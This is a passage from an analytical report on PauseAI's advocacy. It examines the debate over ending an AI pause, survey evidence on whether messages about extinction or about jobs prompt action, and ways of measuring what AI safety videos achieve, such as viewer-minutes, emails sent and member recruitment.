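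These limits would turn a ban that affects a few companies into control over a whole industry and part of computer science. PauseAI compares the restrictions on algorithms to bans on child sexual abuse images, but police can recognise an illegal image far more easily than a dangerous improvement in an algorithm. A gentler remedy would be to end the pause slowly. An agency strong enough to stop large training runs could also let them grow a little each year, if it kept its authority.

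Some people who worry about overhang would prefer to let developers learn as much as they safely can and pause just before the danger point. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore compared this to braking right before a cliff without knowing where the cliff is. She argued that anyone who knew where it was would already have solved much of the problem. This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't reduce the overhang.

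### Do warnings of extinction make people act?

PauseAI's refusal to soften its message could be a mistake if other messages work better. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study for the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank), the Seismic Foundation (a group of marketers who work on AI safety) and the agency Blue State. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale lets them call every message important.

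Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and ranked worst or second worst in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24, who are probably a large part of the audience for short-form video, ranked them fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post that draws on their work, adds that extinction does not make a motivating story because it leaves nobody to rescue.

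The test used only three messages per theme, so one bad sentence could sharply lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. It also relied on people predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A jobs video might therefore win attention without producing many letters to politicians.

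Evidence of a decline in concern is weaker still. The same post cites a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, three of whom work for Seismic or its partner agency, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. Differently worded questions may explain the difference, and neither figure is a good reason to drop the subject.

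Other studies have found that warnings of catastrophe do change minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before a Harvard event to 70% afterwards. The shift was largest among attendees who knew least about the subject, though people who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical. Wilson ran a pilot experiment in which participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks, which is much closer to the length of a short video. Afterwards 79% reported more concern, and 80% more support for federal regulation. These results are compatible with the message test, because a warning can persuade people who hear it out and still do worse than a message about jobs when the two compete for attention.

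PauseAI has started to use that difference. Its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" opens with employment and moves on to extinction. The French chapter collected more than seventy testimonies for it and reused them as content. Da Rui and Fournes have some evidence that people will follow the argument that far. They report that at the assembly after the London march, participants who had come because of present-day harms arrived at the demand for a pause on their own. A founding director of PauseAI Australia was less sure, and estimated in a comment on their appeal that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about their other grievances with AI.

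## How many people the videos reach, and what they do next

There is no reliable dated count of the PauseAI channel's subscribers, total views or uploads, or of the views on its most popular videos. There is better evidence on how other people's videos about AI risk perform, and a little on how viewers join PauseAI.

### Other channels on AI risk

A tracker dated 19 March 2026 covers nine YouTube channels on AI risk, including Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, and the channel of Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers on AI safety. One of the nine had 162,000 subscribers. PauseAI's channel is not on the list, but that is weak evidence about its size, because the compiler set no minimum number of subscribers and was more interested in how fast channels grow than in how big they are. They may have left PauseAI out because its channel was small, because it belongs to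 a campaign group, or because they never thought of it.

Some of these channels have far more money than PauseAI. AI in Context, run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent about $126,000 on one video, including staff time. That is about a fifth of everything PauseAI spent in its first three years. Rational Animations has spent about $4.4 million in total. A cheap video can still do well. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) cites *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd that had reached 500,000 views and that he believes cost less than $20,000.

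Campaign groups can also find viewers by working with someone who already has an audience. ControlAI, which briefs politicians on the dangers of advanced AI, made a video with Rational Animations that got 1.4 million views. We can't tell how much the partnership added without a figure for ControlAI's own videos, but few campaign groups could expect an audience that large on their own. PauseAI's people also reach existing audiences when they appear on other people's podcasts, and those views don't show up on PauseAI's channel.

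### Did the audience grow in September 2026?

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September 2026, and PauseAI's audience may well have grown too, but no counts from before and after are available. A jump in views would also be hard to interpret, because on 24 August YouTube began counting a view from the first frame of a video, as IBTimes UK's *YouTube View Counts Set to Climb From August 24* (2026) reported. Counts were therefore due to rise even if people watched no more than before. YouTube changed the rules again in November, this time for people watching together, according to Press Publish's *YouTube Changed What Counts as Views (Again)* (2026). Subscriber numbers would be a safer guide to what happened in September, because neither change applied to them.

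The August change may also have made it harder for PauseAI to get noticed. Mendez (2026) reported in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* that creators feared a flood of cheap AI-generated videos. If they were right, PauseAI now competes with more of these videos, which it forbids its own members to publish.

### Counting minutes instead of views

A view can mean a second of a clip or an hour of a talk. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, who had called PauseAI's protests juvenile, and Austin Chen proposed a way to compare AI safety channels by how long people watch. Their basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person:

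viewer-minutes = views × length in minutes × share of the video watched

They used a script to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube. They used creators' own data on the share of each video watched where they could get it, and otherwise assumed 33%. For example, if 5,000 people watched a ten-minute PauseAI video and saw 33% of it on average, the total would be 5,000 × 10 × 0.33, or 16,500 viewer-minutes. Abramovitch estimated that Robert Miles's channel had reached 31.6 million viewer-minutes, roughly 1,900 times as many.

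They then multiply the viewer-minutes by three weights:

- **Audience:** an average person counts as 1, and someone with more influence or resources counts for more. Most channels should score between 1 and 10.
- **Fidelity:** this is how well a minute of the video gets an important message across, compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video, which counts as 1.
- **Message:** this runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear that message.

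Abramovitch used a pause as his example of the message weight. Someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and values "pause AI" half as much, would give a pause video 0.5. If the imaginary PauseAI video has an audience weight of 2 and a fidelity weight of 0.4, a committed supporter of a pause would score it at 13,200 adjusted viewer-minutes, and the person who prefers careers would score it at 6,600. Someone who thought a pause would do harm would give it a negative score. People who share a goal can use the method to choose between videos, but it gives an opponent of a pause no reason to think that PauseAI's videos do any good.

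The last step is to divide by cost. Abramovitch and Chen found that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They count unpaid work as a cost, at the rate the person could earn elsewhere, which matters a lot for PauseAI because volunteers make many of its videos. By the supporter's score, the imaginary video could cost no more than $88 to reach 150 per dollar, which probably wouldn't cover a day's editing. But buying 16,500 viewer-minutes by promoting existing videos on YouTube would cost about $2,000 at the prices Abramovitch quotes. A modest video that people find for themselves can therefore be better value than advertising, even if it falls well short of the best channels.

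Abramovitch and Chen explain the data for five channels in detail. PauseAI is not one of them, and they give it no score in their discussion.

The share watched is a weak point in any such estimate. Trazzi, who runs an interview channel, replied that viewers watched only 12% of his most popular podcasts on average. For an hour-long conference talk with 5,000 views, using 12% instead of 33% cuts the total from 99,000 viewer-minutes to 36,000. YouTube's new counting rule can also inflate the estimate. If 3,000 more people open the imaginary ten-minute video and leave at once, it now shows 8,000 views and the formula gives 26,400 viewer-minutes, although total viewing time has barely changed. Estimates for videos released since August 2026 therefore need new data on the share watched.

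### Short clips or longer videos?

Abramovitch and Chen got their best results from channels that earn their own money and from well-made videos of five to thirty minutes. Long podcasts and short-form videos did worse. In a funding plan written before it hired its first organising director, PauseAI said it would make more videos, "focused on shorts", even if it raised no more money. With another €200,000, it would have hired a specialist video creator and set up a system for translating videos so that national groups could post them regularly.

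Views of Tom Bibby's videos varied widely by platform. According to his appeal on Manifund, in one month they received 372,000 views on Instagram, 23,000 on YouTube and 21,000 on TikTok, so Instagram accounted for almost nine in ten. Of the YouTube views, 6,000 were on long-form videos and 17,000 on short ones. These figures cover only his own accounts after he left PauseAI, so they don't measure the size of PauseAI's audience.

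Bibby's YouTube clips got more views than his long videos, but the long videos may have got more viewing time. If they lasted ten minutes and people watched a third of each, they produced about 20,000 viewer-minutes. The clips would have produced only 8,500, even if each lasted half a minute and everyone watched to the end. On the same generous assumption, his Instagram views would come to 186,000 viewer-minutes, far more than all his YouTube videos combined. Abramovitch would discount that total heavily, because he thinks short-form audiences are much less valuable. Even so, a group that films a clip for YouTube Shorts has good reason to post it on Instagram as well.

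### Minutes watched or emails sent?

Trazzi, who was on hunger strike when Bibby interviewed him, thinks watch time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. He would replace it with views multiplied by the share that lead to a successful action, and keep the three weights. Another critic, Michael Dickens, suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first.

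Abramovitch answered that longer videos are much more likely to make people act, and asked when anyone had last done something because of a video of a minute or less. He also said he ultimately wanted to buy engagement, career changes, protests and letters to the government. Trazzi replied that, in that case, a channel missing from the ranking should have come first.

That channel, Siliconversations, was still fairly unknown in May 2025, when it released a video about how viewers could email their representatives in 17 seconds with a tool made by ControlAI. The video got at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. Trazzi believes, from talking to the people involved, that ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations led to many fewer emails from its 1.4 million views, which would be fewer than one for every 700.

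Trazzi has a stake in this argument because his own clips and interviews ranked near the bottom under Abramovitch's weights. The comparison also rests partly on private conversations, and some viewers may have sent more than one email. But these problems can't easily explain such a wide gap. Trazzi attributes it to Siliconversations devoting the whole video to sending the email, while other creators talk about AI risk in general and leave a link below.

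Trazzi's measure is the better one for PauseAI, which considers emails to politicians the most useful thing most people can do. At the Siliconversations rate, a PauseAI video with 5,000 views would produce 125 emails, though this is only an illustration and most videos would probably do worse. That many emails would still be a useful contribution compared with the 1,000 or more that the French chapter's jobs campaign is thought to have generated. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians pay more attention to how many constituents write, and how much effort they make, than to how well they write.

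Trazzi admits that counting emails misses slower effects. One video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. He would therefore compare videos with the same purpose. Short clips introduce people to the subject, videos like the Siliconversations one are meant to get them to act, and technical podcasts mostly inform people who already work on it.

### From viewer to member

PauseAI wants videos to lead people to its website. In PauseAI's account of the "member journey", someone might first hear of the group through social media, a newspaper, a podcast or a search engine. They learn more on the website, where PauseAI encourages them on every page to join. They fill in a form saying where they live and how they could help, and PauseAI invites them to its Discord server. Volunteers then contact them by email or on Discord and suggest vacancies and teams. A member officially becomes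 a volunteer after finding a team and signing an agreement.

Many people who join the Discord server do not go on to volunteer. The same early funding plan reported more than 2,000 members on the server and just over 100 volunteers, or about one for every twenty members. The 2,000 members PauseAI reported in 2024 were therefore probably Discord accounts, many of which may have belonged to people who visited only once.

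The most direct evidence that video recruits people to PauseAI is Trazzi's remark that an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence, "led to a lot of people signing up for PauseAI". Trazzi gives no number and doesn't explain how he knows. He mentions the interview as an example of what podcasts can do, so it is better evidence that guest appearances and sympathetic hosts recruit people than that PauseAI's own channel does.

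Until 2026, PauseAI could not track how many people took part in its campaigns. It then introduced Activoice, a tool that lets people send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute, and got its first real participation figures. But nobody has published a breakdown of how volunteer applicants first heard of the group. Giving each video its own link to the sign-up form and to Activoice would be an easy way to find out.

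Without such links, other explanations for the sign-ups are at least as plausible. PauseAI received a Google Ads grant of $10,000 a month, and those ads send people to the website without their seeing a video. PauseAI also considers protests a great way to recruit. *One year of PauseAI UK* credits the group's high search ranking and recognisable name with letting it grow automatically as more people become worried about AI. The tens of thousands of sign-ups that Foot reported in September 2026 fit that account because they came during a surge of news coverage.

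Research on social movements also gives reason to doubt that videos produce many committed members. Da Rui and Fournes cite findings that people mostly join movements through someone they already trust. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All of them believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends among the participants and experience of organising. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that broad exposure can spread easy actions, but that people need repeated contact with others they trust before they take a public stand that requires sacrifice.

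This research is decades old, and PauseAI is a partial exception because Meindertsma recruited its first members online. Still, the research fits the evidence from video reasonably well. A stranger on YouTube can persuade someone to spend 17 seconds on an email, but protesting outside an AI company takes more commitment, and most people would rather do it with a friend.

Da Rui and Fournes also say newcomers are arriving faster than PauseAI as a whole can take them in, although some chapters have room. Vael Gates, who used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that both grassroots and communications work are badly short of money. Another organiser would probably bring PauseAI more active volunteers than another video maker would, though the video maker might well produce more emails.
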